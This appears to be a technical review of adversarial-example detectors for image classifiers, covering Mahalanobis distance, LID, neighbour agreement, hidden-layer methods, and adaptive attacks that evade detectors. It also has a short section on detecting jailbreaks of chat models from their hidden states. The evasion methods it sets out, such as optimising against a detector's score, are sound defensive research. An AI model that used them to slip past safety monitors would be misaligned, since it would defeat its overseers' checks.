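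On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detects the Carlini-Wagner attack with an AUROC of 0.99 and FGSM with 0.82, compared with 0.91 and 0.65 for kernel density. They used default attack settings and didn't search for the strongest attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2018) varied the attack's confidence κ and found that LID had limited power to characterise the resulting adversarial examples. It was ineffective against examples made on a different network.

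### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats every direction in embedding space alike, although benign embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this into account. They calculate the mean μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how training embeddings spread around their class means. The squared distance to class c is

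d_c² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the suspicion score is the smallest d_c² over all classes.

For an example in two dimensions, suppose that truck embeddings consist of two numbers, a and b, with a mean of (0, 0). Both have a standard deviation of 1, and they have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the truck mean is then

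d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

Take two images with embeddings at (1, −1) and (2, 2), and assume that all other classes are far away.

| Embedding | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Benign trucks at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 | 1 in 22,000 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1 in 8 |

The last column assumes a normal distribution. The embedding at (1, −1) is closer to the mean, and neither coordinate is unusual by itself, but benign trucks almost never have this combination. A detector using Euclidean distance could flag it only by also flagging about a third of benign trucks.

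Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by linking it to the softmax classifier. If the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the term f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) is the same for every class and cancels out when the classes are compared. The remaining terms are linear in f(x), like the logits. The reverse doesn't follow, because a network with a linear final layer can have embeddings of almost any shape.

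Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider the shared covariance implausible and give another reason for the score's success. They write the squared distance as

d² = Σ y_i² / λ_i

where y_i is the embedding's offset from the mean along the i-th principal component and λ_i is the variance of benign embeddings along it. A small offset counts heavily if benign embeddings hardly vary in that direction. In the truck example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where a and b rise together and 0.1 across it. The embedding at (1, −1) is offset only across the diagonal, by √2, which gives 2/0.1 = 20.

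They tested this on a ResNet with a 512-number embedding, trained on CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with only the first nine principal components and 20.5% with only the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detecting photographs of house numbers, which don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Their AUROC was 0.94, about the same as with all the components, compared with 0.88 for the first nine.

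FGSM images also varied more than benign ones along the components where benign images vary little. An attack can therefore move the embedding to the wrong class in the few directions that determine the label and still change it detectably in hundreds of others. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a version of the score that ignores classes and measures the distance from the average of all training embeddings. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this version and the original both detected Carlini-Wagner examples with an AUROC of 0.96.

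These figures for adversarial examples combine distances from several layers, including the last. Lee and colleagues calculate the distance after each block of the network and weight the distances using a logistic regression trained on adversarial and benign images. Before scoring an image, they also change its pixels slightly to make it look more typical, because this separated ordinary from abnormal images better. For DeepFool, some earlier layers gave better results than the last one.

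### Agreement among nearest neighbours

The fourth score uses the labels of the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reason that a misclassified truck still resembles other trucks in its pixels, so some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class. At every layer, they find the 75 training images with the most similar activations, measured by cosine similarity. For each possible label j, they add up the neighbours that have a different label:

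α(x, j) = Σ (number of neighbours at this layer whose label is not j)

where the sum runs over all layers. They compare α with the values for a separate set of benign images and their correct labels. The share of these images with a value at least as high is the support for label j. The method predicts the label with the most support, and calls that support the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose that an altered truck passes through three layers. Its 75 neighbours are 60 trucks and 15 automobiles at the first layer, 40 trucks and 35 automobiles at the second, and 75 automobiles at the third. α, the number of neighbours with a different label, is 60 + 40 + 0 = 100 for "automobile" and 15 + 35 + 75 = 125 for "truck". The method predicts "automobile" because its α is lower, but if 15 of 750 benign images have a value of 100 or more, the credibility is 2%. The last layer adds nothing to α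 for "automobile", because all its neighbours have that label. Comparing neighbours' labels can therefore catch an attack that lands among benign last-layer embeddings of the wrong class only if the comparison includes earlier layers.

Papernot and McDaniel mainly report how often the method recovers the correct label. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it classified 80.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples correctly, compared with 4.7% for the undefended network. It classified only 17.9% of BIM examples correctly. They found that fewer neighbours agreed with the wrong label for Carlini-Wagner examples than for benign images, which fits an attack that stops near the boundary.

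Most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 could also flag up to about half of all benign images. A practical advantage of the method is that defenders can choose the threshold to limit false positives. A defender who flags inputs with a credibility below 0.05 can expect to flag at most about 5% of benign images, provided that new benign images resemble the ones used for calibration.

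### Stronger attacks and other networks

Lee and colleagues tested three of the scores on more modern networks, again against an attacker who ignored the detector. The table compares their results with those of Ma and colleagues, who used a 12-layer network. All figures are AUROCs for detecting Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10.

| Score | 12-layer network | DenseNet | 34-layer ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
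| Kernel density | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| LID | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.87 | 0.96 |

On the two newer networks, kernel density did little better than guessing, even though Lee and colleagues combined it with the network's highest softmax probability. This agrees with the result of Carlini and Wagner, who also used a ResNet. The attack settings may also have differed, so the network may not be the only cause.

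The type of attack also made a large difference. On the ResNet, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC above 0.99 for FGSM but only 0.92 for DeepFool. With a detector trained only on FGSM examples, the AUROC for DeepFool fell to 0.78.

A detector trained on one attack can rank images backwards on another. Ma and colleagues trained one on FGSM examples using only the dropout measure, then tested it on a version of BIM that keeps altering the image long after the label has changed. The AUROC was 0.03, so the detector nearly always scored benign images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. They suggest that these attacks push images so far past the boundary that switching off half the units no longer affects the answer, which makes the network's predictions seem more certain for adversarial examples than for benign ones.

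Newer papers use these scores mainly as baselines. In *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), the attacks again targeted only the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet as the classifier, neighbour agreement had an AUROC of 0.62 for FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.51 for PGD and 0.52 for AutoAttack. LID reached only 0.56 for AutoAttack, even when its training data included that attack. Against PGD on ImageNet, LID had an AUROC of 0.98 when its training data included PGD examples and 0.53 when it didn't.

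The Mahalanobis score has held up best. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), it came second for most attacks on CIFAR-10, behind the paper's own method, which correctly classified about 97% of samples as benign or adversarial. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), it beat the new method at detecting Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool examples on CIFAR-100. But in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical X-rays and scans, it was less accurate than the new method and produced more false positives. Researchers have less reason to carefully tune an old score that they use as a baseline, so such comparisons may understate its performance.

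The lowest recent figures for the Mahalanobis score come from a harder test, in which the attacks took each detector into account. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the scores on the embeddings of one fixed vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.69 for both Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, and 0.66 for LID.

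### What AUROC hides

A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 may still not be ready for use, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a million inputs include 100 adversarial ones. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 of them, together with 49,995 benign inputs, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct.

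For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one benign input in 11,000, without any loss of true positives. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, too few to measure that rate reliably.

AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use because they flag a large share of benign inputs. Two invented detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.96, the Mahalanobis figure for Carlini-Wagner examples on the ResNet, and still perform very differently at a low false positive rate. In detector A, benign and adversarial scores follow normal distributions of equal width. Detector B scores 92% of adversarial examples higher than any benign image, and the other 8% have the same score distribution as benign images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 27% of adversarial examples and B catches 92%. If 100 of a million inputs are adversarial,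 each detector raises about 1,000 false alarms, with 27 correct alarms for A and 92 for B. With a higher threshold, B would raise no false alarms and still catch 92%.

The choice of benign images can also affect the measured false positive rate. Ma and colleagues discarded every test image that the network misclassified before any attack, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A deployed detector has to score such images too. Many of them probably have embeddings between the class clusters, where a detector is likely to mistake them for attacks, so the false positive rate could be higher in deployment than in the experiment.

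## Do several layers, or the network's sensitivity, reveal more than the last-layer embedding?

If an attacker moves a truck's embedding into the middle of the benign automobile embeddings, a detector that uses only that embedding cannot detect the attack. Earlier layers may still reveal it, because the perturbation is small there and grows with depth. Su and colleagues labeled every PGD image by the nearest benign class mean at each layer of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. In the last layer, this rule, like the network itself, classified almost no images correctly, but in early layers it was right for about 40% of both training and test images.

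### Why a mismatch between layers could be a signal

A benign image of an automobile normally produces automobile-like activations throughout the network. An altered image of a truck can produce truck-like activations in the early layers and automobile-like ones at the end. These activations are ordinary separately but rare together, so a detector that compares layers could flag an image whose last-layer embedding is typical. The early layers alone are of little use for detection. Su and colleagues found that adversarial images clustered as tightly there as benign ones, and they describe the two as indistinguishable at that depth.

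The simplest rule would flag an image whenever its early-layer label differs from the network's prediction. This would raise far too many false alarms, because the classes have barely begun to separate in early layers and the nearest mean is often wrong for benign images too. If the early label is right for half of benign images and the network is right for nearly all of them, the rule flags about 50% of benign images and about 93% of adversarial ones. The 93% includes the 40% whose early label is correct and most of the rest, whose wrong early label rarely matches the network's wrong prediction. A useful detector has to measure the degree of mismatch. One way is to add up neighbours' labels over all layers, as Papernot and McDaniel did, but this performed close to chance against PGD on a newer CIFAR-10 network.

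### Large jumps between layers

Yun and colleagues start from the hypothesis that an adversarial change grows abruptly at a few layers. Let z_k be the activations of layer k and D_k how many numbers they contain. For an image x and an altered version x′, they calculate the change per number and its growth to the next layer:

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

They set an upper bound on A_k for each layer using harmless changes (random cropping, horizontal flipping and random noise). Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, A_k exceeded the bound in at least one layer for 87.5% of attacked images but only 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest A_k made up 70% of the total.

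Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because the product of the A_k is the overall growth of a change from pixels to logits. Flipping a picture changes its pixels a lot and its logits little, so the change grows very little overall. An adversarial change is tiny in the pixels but large in the logits, so it must grow somewhere in the network. Random noise is a fairer comparison than flipping because it also starts out small.

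The 70% figure is more direct evidence that the growth is abrupt, but a layer that makes all its values larger would have a high A_k for any change. Chen and colleagues divided by the size of the activations and saw the difference build up gradually in GoogLeNet.

A deployed detector doesn't have the original image for comparison, so Yun and colleagues designed two scores that need only the image it receives. For the first, they train small networks on benign images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from the last-layer embedding. If an altered image of a truck has an automobile's embedding, the reconstruction should resemble the middle-layer activations for an automobile, and the actual activations will differ from it. The score is high if the reconstruction errors are large on average and concentrated in a few layers.

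The second score measures how stable the prediction is. The detector applies up to six learned transformations to the image. Yun and colleagues tuned these on benign images to change the activations but keep the prediction the same. An image is suspicious if its prediction changes a lot relative to its activations. To combine the scores, they convert each score's rank among benign images to a position on a normal distribution, then add the squares of these positions.

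The combined score worked very well against attackers who ignored the detector. On a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and AutoAttack and 0.96 for Square Attack. On ImageNet, it was 0.98 for FGSM, above 0.99 for PGD and 0.91 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The defender needs no adversarial examples for training, but needs benign images from the setting where the detector will be used. A threshold set for 5% false positives gave 5.6% on new images from the same source. The detector could flag too many images when lighting, image quality or other conditions changed, but Yun and colleagues corrected this by resetting the threshold on images from the new conditions.

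They also tested adaptive attackers. One attack used PGD to minimise

−L(x + δ) + λ · S(x + δ)

where L is the classification loss, S is the combined detector score and λ sets the balance between them. They counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image and the detector missed it. At a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly. A second method, Orthogonal-PGD, left 34% at the same budget and 75% at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255.

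Yun and colleagues compared the direction that best promotes misclassification with the one that best lowers the reconstruction score and found a median cosine of −0.76, so a step that helps the attacker with one aim usually hurts the other. The attacker still achieved both on more than three quarters of the images.

When an adversarially trained classifier replaced the ordinary one, the system withstood the first attack on more than 93% of the images initially classified correctly. That is unusually high for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks on the detector and repeated restarts still need to be tried.

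### Sharpening the clusters at every layer

Early layers give weak evidence of an attack because their classes overlap so much. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, try to fix this without changing the classifier. They attach a small auxiliary network to each of several layers that compresses the layer's activations into a unit vector with fewer dimensions. They train these networks on benign images with ArcFace, a loss function from face recognition. ArcFace gives each class a centre on the unit sphere and measures the angle θ between an image's vector and each centre. For the correct class, it replaces cos θ with cos(θ + m), where m is a fixed margin. This treats the image as further from its own centre than it is, so training has to pull each class into a tighter cluster to compensate.

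An existing detector then takes the new vectors as input. Mizrahi and colleagues tried neighbour agreement and deep neural rejection. Deep neural rejection trains a classifier at each of several layers and rejects an image if the classifiers' combined output fits no class. They tested on CIFAR-10, on a dataset of 45 kinds of mammal, and on six ImageNet classes, each with a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The table gives the average F1 score at 8/255. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged images that are adversarial.

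| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Neighbour agreement with auxiliary networks | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Deep neural rejection | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Deep neural rejection with auxiliary networks | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Feature squeezing, the comparison method in the last row, checks whether the prediction changes when the image is simplified, for example by reducing the number of colour levels. It did best on FGSM.

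These F1 scores make detection look better than it is. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image already scores 0.67, and many of the individual results for plain deep neural rejection are almost exactly that. The averages also hide cases where adding the auxiliary networks lowered the score. On the ImageNet classes with VGG-16, deep neural rejection alone scored 0.98 against AutoAttack, but only 0.82 with the auxiliary networks.

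Mizrahi and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each combination of attack, network and dataset to maximize F1. A real defender doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one threshold beforehand. All the attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the paper gives no evidence about an adaptive attacker.

### Recording the whole computation

A detector can use the path an image takes through the whole network, rather than a few chosen layers. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns each run of the classifier into a graph. The nodes are the channels or units that respond strongly to the image, each with summary statistics such as its average activation, and the edges carry the weights that connect them. A second neural network, trained on graphs from benign and adversarial images, classifies each new graph as benign or adversarial.

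Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a detector for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using 800 benign and 800 adversarial graphs per attack, and tested it on 200 of each. Its accuracy was between 97% and 99% for six attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, which is only two of the 200 benign test images, it caught 89% to 99% of adversarial images.

They also trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed above 96%, which they consider their best evidence for a pattern common to all attacks. The accuracies are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test set had only about 60 images.

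The attack budget is a bigger problem because it let pixel values change by up to 0.3 (about 77/255), nearly ten times the standard limit of 8/255. Changes this large are easy to see, and they could affect nearly every layer in ways that a change of 8/255 would not. Recording a graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image in the measured runs, so Ben Hmida and colleagues recommend the method for investigating incidents afterwards. They acknowledge that they didn't test an adaptive attacker.

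### Moving a detector to another network

A detector built on hidden layers depends on the network it protects. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) asked whether a defender who replaces the classifier can keep the old detector. Their detector summarises four stages of the network as 128-number vectors and links these by cosine similarity to form a graph. A small neural network, trained on benign and PGD images, then classifies the graph.

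To move the detector, they freeze this graph part and learn only how to translate the new network's activations for it. For each stage they take the vector v_new from the new network and v_old from the old one, both for the same image, and calculate

v = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number in the vector can shift by more than 0.1. The method has to run the old network alongside the new one, which adds computation.

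Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of network on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of small photographs). Averaged over all tests, the old detector had an AUROC of 0.30 without adaptation and 0.88 with it. A detector trained from scratch on the new network reached 0.84. Training from scratch was slightly better than adaptation when only 1% of the data was available for the new network.

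All these figures come from adaptive attacks at 8/255, which maximised the classification loss minus the detector's loss for the label "benign". Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the AUROC of 0.30 to mismatched representations between the two networks, but such an attack can also push the AUROC below 0.5 by lowering the suspicion score.

The 0.88 may also overstate how well the adapted detector works. Its AUROC was 0.84 against one-step FGSM and 0.91 against a 100-step attack, so the more thorough attack was easier to detect. A likely reason is that the attacks gave equal weight throughout to changing the label and evading the detector, so a long attack could keep pushing the image deeper into the wrong class at the expense of hiding it. An attacker who focused only on evading the detector once the label had changed would probably do better. Even against the attacks tested, the adapted detector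 classified only 71% of images correctly at its standard threshold.

### Could the image alone give the same signal?

None of these experiments proves that the detectors respond to a conflict between classes. They could be responding to the added noise, which leaves traces in every layer.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a detector can work using noise alone. Its detector calculates 51 numbers from the image without running the classifier under attack. Of these, 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and nine describe how the image divides into coarse and fine patterns. The rest measure edges, texture and the distance from a reference set of ordinary images. A small standard classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

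When Yang and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same attack, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9% for FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. When the attacks differed, accuracy ranged from 86% to 99.6%. The AUROC usually stayed near 0.99 even where accuracy fell, so the detector's ranking of images transferred to new attacks better than its threshold did. Grosse and colleagues' statistical test on raw images had failed to detect well-made adversarial examples, but it tested for any difference between two groups, whereas this detector learns from examples which differences to use.

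The paper also includes a proof of linear separability, but it shows only that a flat boundary can separate one image from its altered version, which is true of any two different points. It does not guarantee that a single boundary works for all images.

For images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, detection accuracy rose with the perturbation limit, from 87% at 16/255 to 92% at 32/255 and 98% without a limit. Yang and colleagues report no attack designed to fool the detector. An attacker could try one, since many of the 51 numbers change smoothly with the pixels.

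A detector that uses hidden layers therefore has to beat this kind of baseline before we can learn much about embeddings from its success. The problem also affects *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single linear layer on the features of vision transformers and reports an AUROC above 0.95 for six attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the accuracy of one of the networks only from 79% to 51%, so many of the altered images didn't fool it. A detector that flags such images is recognising the perturbation, since the network didn't misclassify them. A useful control would be a set of benign images with random noise of the same strength.

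### How unevenly the last layer responds

A detector can also measure how the network would respond to further small changes at the point where the input landed. Bell and colleagues' persistence, which adds noise and watches for a change of label, is one such measure. The condition number is another. It comes from the Jacobian of a single layer, from its inputs to its outputs, and compares the directions that the layer stretches most and least. Take two layers with these Jacobians:

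| | Matrix (rows separated by a semicolon) | Change (1, 1) becomes | Change (1, −1) becomes | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2, 1.8; 1.8, 2 | (3.8, 3.8) | (0.2, −0.2) | 3.8 / 0.2 = 19 |
| Layer B | 2, 1.9; 1.9, 2 | (3.9, 3.9) | (0.1, −0.1) | 3.9 / 0.1 = 39 |

The condition number is the larger stretching factor divided by the smaller. Layer B's larger factor is only slightly higher than layer A's, but its condition number is twice as high because it nearly flattens the direction with the smaller factor. A high condition number therefore means that a layer's response is uneven, not necessarily that it is strong.

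Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, applied this to BERT, a 12-layer language model that they fine-tuned to label short film reviews as positive or negative. Text has no pixel budget. Two of their attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with similar ones, and the third, DeepWordBug, changes individual characters. The cosine distance between embeddings hardly separated attacked texts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. The condition number of the last layer did much better, but only in the fine-tuned model:

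| Attack | AUROC after fine-tuning | AUROC without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| PWWS | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The comparison without fine-tuning is a useful control. Both models received the same texts, so odd wording alone should have raised the condition number in both. Sapenov and Sapenov conclude that fine-tuning creates the signal along with the class boundary, and that every attack has to cross that boundary.

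For TextFooler, the condition number averaged 20 for ordinary texts (standard deviation 9) and 39 for attacked ones (standard deviation 13). The two distributions overlap a lot, even with an AUROC of 0.91. If both were normal, a threshold with 5% false positives would catch about 60% of the attacked texts.

The signal might only show that a text lies near the decision boundary, because attacks that stop at the first change of label tend to leave texts there. Ambiguous reviews that nobody has altered would then look suspicious too. Sapenov and Sapenov say that the condition number is independent of the classifier's confidence, which would count against this explanation.

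The study's presentation slides and the abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* disagree on both the direction of the effect and the layers where it appears. The slides give the figures above and report no signal in layers 1 to 9, whereas the abstract reports lower condition numbers for attacked texts in early layers, with AUROCs of 0.72 for TextFooler, 0.75 for DeepWordBug and 0.59 for PWWS. The result therefore needs independent replication before anyone builds a detector on it. Sapenov and Sapenov also did not test an adaptive attacker. They leave open whether an attack could cross the boundary while keeping the condition number low, but suspect that the geometry may prevent it.

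### Hidden states of chat models

Researchers have also looked for differences between layers in chat models, where the attack is usually a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, found preliminary differences between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts in the layers of two open models, GPT-J and Mamba2. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares hidden states at every layer in several model families. In Mamba models, the two kinds of prompt separate in early layers and more strongly in deeper ones. The separation can depend heavily on which ordinary prompts are used. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a measure of how entropy changes inside Llama-3.1-8B separated harmful prompts well from routine requests, but much less well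 from acceptable prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a request to write an email asking for someone's login details. The comparison with images is loose because an adversarial image of a truck shows the same truck as the original and differs by at most 8/255 per pixel value, whereas a jailbreak and a routine request differ in subject, wording and often length, any of which could separate their hidden states. Comparing each jailbreak with the same harmful request in plain words would be closer to the image case.

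## What happens when the attacker takes the detector into account?

A detector's suspicion score depends on the pixels, just as the logits do. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore search for an image that gets both a wrong label and an ordinary score, usually by following the gradients of the logits and the score. Since 2017, researchers have tried this against many detectors and have usually succeeded.

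### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Each detector faced up to three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who adapted the attack to it, and one who had to develop the attack on a substitute detector. The attacks were targeted and searched for the smallest change that worked, so the average L2 length of the change shows how much harder each detector made the attack.

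Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the oblivious attacker. The adaptive attacker got past all ten. The table shows what this required for five of them.

| Detector | Average L2 change on MNIST | Increase on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | – |
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | under 5% |
| Second network that reads the image | 2.31 | under 5% |
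| Second network that reads a hidden layer | not tested | 34% |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | 3.81 | none needed |
| Variation under dropout | 3.68 | about fivefold |

Evading the density detector required the largest changes on MNIST, large enough for people to begin to notice them. Carlini and Wagner aimed for a density higher than that of half the training images, so a defender couldn't catch the altered digit without also flagging about half of the benign ones. On CIFAR-10, the detector was ineffective even without an attempt to evade it, because 80% of adversarial examples already had a higher density than their originals.

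No detector forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. The dropout detector required the largest changes, with an average L2 size of 1.1. That is over twice the now-standard budget of 0.5, so some of these attacks would count as failures today even though the changes were invisible.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They had combined the label and the detector's score in a single function whose values varied too widely for gradient descent to work well. When they used a function that was easier to optimize, 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to withstand an adaptive attacker.

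### A failed attack can be a weak attack

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on their own detector, which uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images, even when the detector used only one layer. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the failure to the optimisation. LID depends on an image's nearest neighbours, and these change as the image moves, so the gradient for the current neighbours is a poor guide to where the score will be low. They got past the detector without using that gradient at all. High-confidence adversarial examples, made with no regard to LID, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% with pixel changes of at most 0.015, or about 4/255. The detector passed 97% of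 them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images. This fits the geometry of a collapsed network, where an embedding at the mean of the wrong class has the same LID as a benign one. (Ma and colleagues told them that they had not intended LID as a defence.)

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences ran their own adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence.

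One of the thirteen was a detector that uses the logits, which are a linear function of the embedding. It adds random noise to the image and checks whether the winning class loses much of its lead. Attacks that stop near a boundary fail this test because noise easily changes the label, and PGD fails it because noise reduces the wrong class's abnormally large lead.

Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the altered image's logits to those of an ordinary image from another class, a version of the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, compared with the 71% its designers had reported. When the attack also accounted for the random noise, the detector caught none. The detector had learned patterns typical of two popular attacks, and an attacker could avoid those patterns and still get the wrong label.

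Even with a well-designed combined objective, an attack can waste steps making an image look less and less suspicious to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, reduced this waste by working on only one goal at each step. One version of their attack also chose steps that disturb the other goal as little as possible. They tested four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen wrong label without detection, at a false positive rate of 5%. The last two columns show the better of the two versions where they ran both.

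| Detector | What it examines | Designers' own test | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity to activation patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | Activations in the fully connected layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
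| Steganalysis | Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At 8/255, most attacks succeeded even when the defender accepted a false positive rate of 50%. The steganalysis result is slightly weaker evidence than the other results because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

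### How easily can an attacker move a Mahalanobis score?

Mahalanobis distance has done better than the other classic scores against attackers who ignore it. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested it on a related task, recognising images that belong to none of the classes a network knows. The network was a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, and the detector had to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from those in CIFAR-10, which look similar but belong to different classes. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.98, slightly better than the human benchmark of about 0.96.

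A tiny change to a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab raised its score from about 1,000, which is typical for CIFAR-100, to about 2,800, which is typical for CIFAR-10. A tiny change also lowered the score of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800 to about 600. Fort then altered 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 per pixel value, an eighth of the usual limit, and the AUROC fell to 0.41. The detector now tended to rate the altered images as more typical of CIFAR-100 than real CIFAR-100 images.

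So a score can be very accurate on ordinary data and still be easy to manipulate. The AUROC of 0.98 describes the scores of unaltered images and doesn't limit how fast the score changes when someone moves the pixels in the most effective direction. Small pixel changes can move the embedding a long way, which affects the detector as well as the classifier. The Mahalanobis formula probably makes this worse, because it gives so much weight to directions in which benign embeddings hardly vary.

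An attacker could lower the detector's score to hide an attack, or raise it on benign images to make them look suspicious, which might overwhelm a defender with false alarms.

Fort's attacker did not also have to change the label, which made the task easier, and could alter many pixels. The transformer enlarges each picture from 32 to 384 pixels a side, and the attack changed the enlarged version. When Fort allowed changes only to the original picture, which has 1/144 as many values, the AUROC at 1/255 fell only to 0.93.

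### An unusual adversarial example from July 2026

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual definition. The change to the image must be larger than some minimum, and the network must keep its original, correct answer. The resulting images look like coloured noise to people, but the network classifies them with almost full confidence. Five volunteers recognised only 9% of CIFAR-10 images changed by an L2 distance of about 12.

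Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of these images, while Mahalanobis distance on the last-layer embedding flagged all of them. Borji then changed the attack to include a small penalty for high Mahalanobis distance. Detection fell to 0%, the network kept the correct label for at least 99% of images, and the size of the change stayed the same. The images also evaded a second detector whose class means and covariance came from separate data. But that detector used embeddings from the same network, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work against an unknown encoder.

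The result is only indirect evidence about small perturbations. Borji's attacker could change the image by up to 24 times the standard L2 budget, and its goals of keeping the label and staying near the class mean were compatible. An ordinary attacker can change the pixels very little and has to move the embedding out of one class and make it resemble those of another. The detector did flag 98% of the ordinary PGD images Borji tested, but the attack that produced them ignored the detector.

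In the same study, a version of the detector with a separate covariance for each class caught none of the adaptive attacks when its threshold was set correctly. With the original threshold it flagged every attacked image, but Borji had set that threshold on the same images used to fit the detector, and it also flagged 77% of new benign images.

### The same test with small perturbations

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly tested detectors against small changes, using each detector's own score to guide targeted attacks at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, 97% to 100% of successful adversarial images got past a Mahalanobis detector. This detector was a simplified version that ignores correlations between embedding dimensions, so the full version might do somewhat better.

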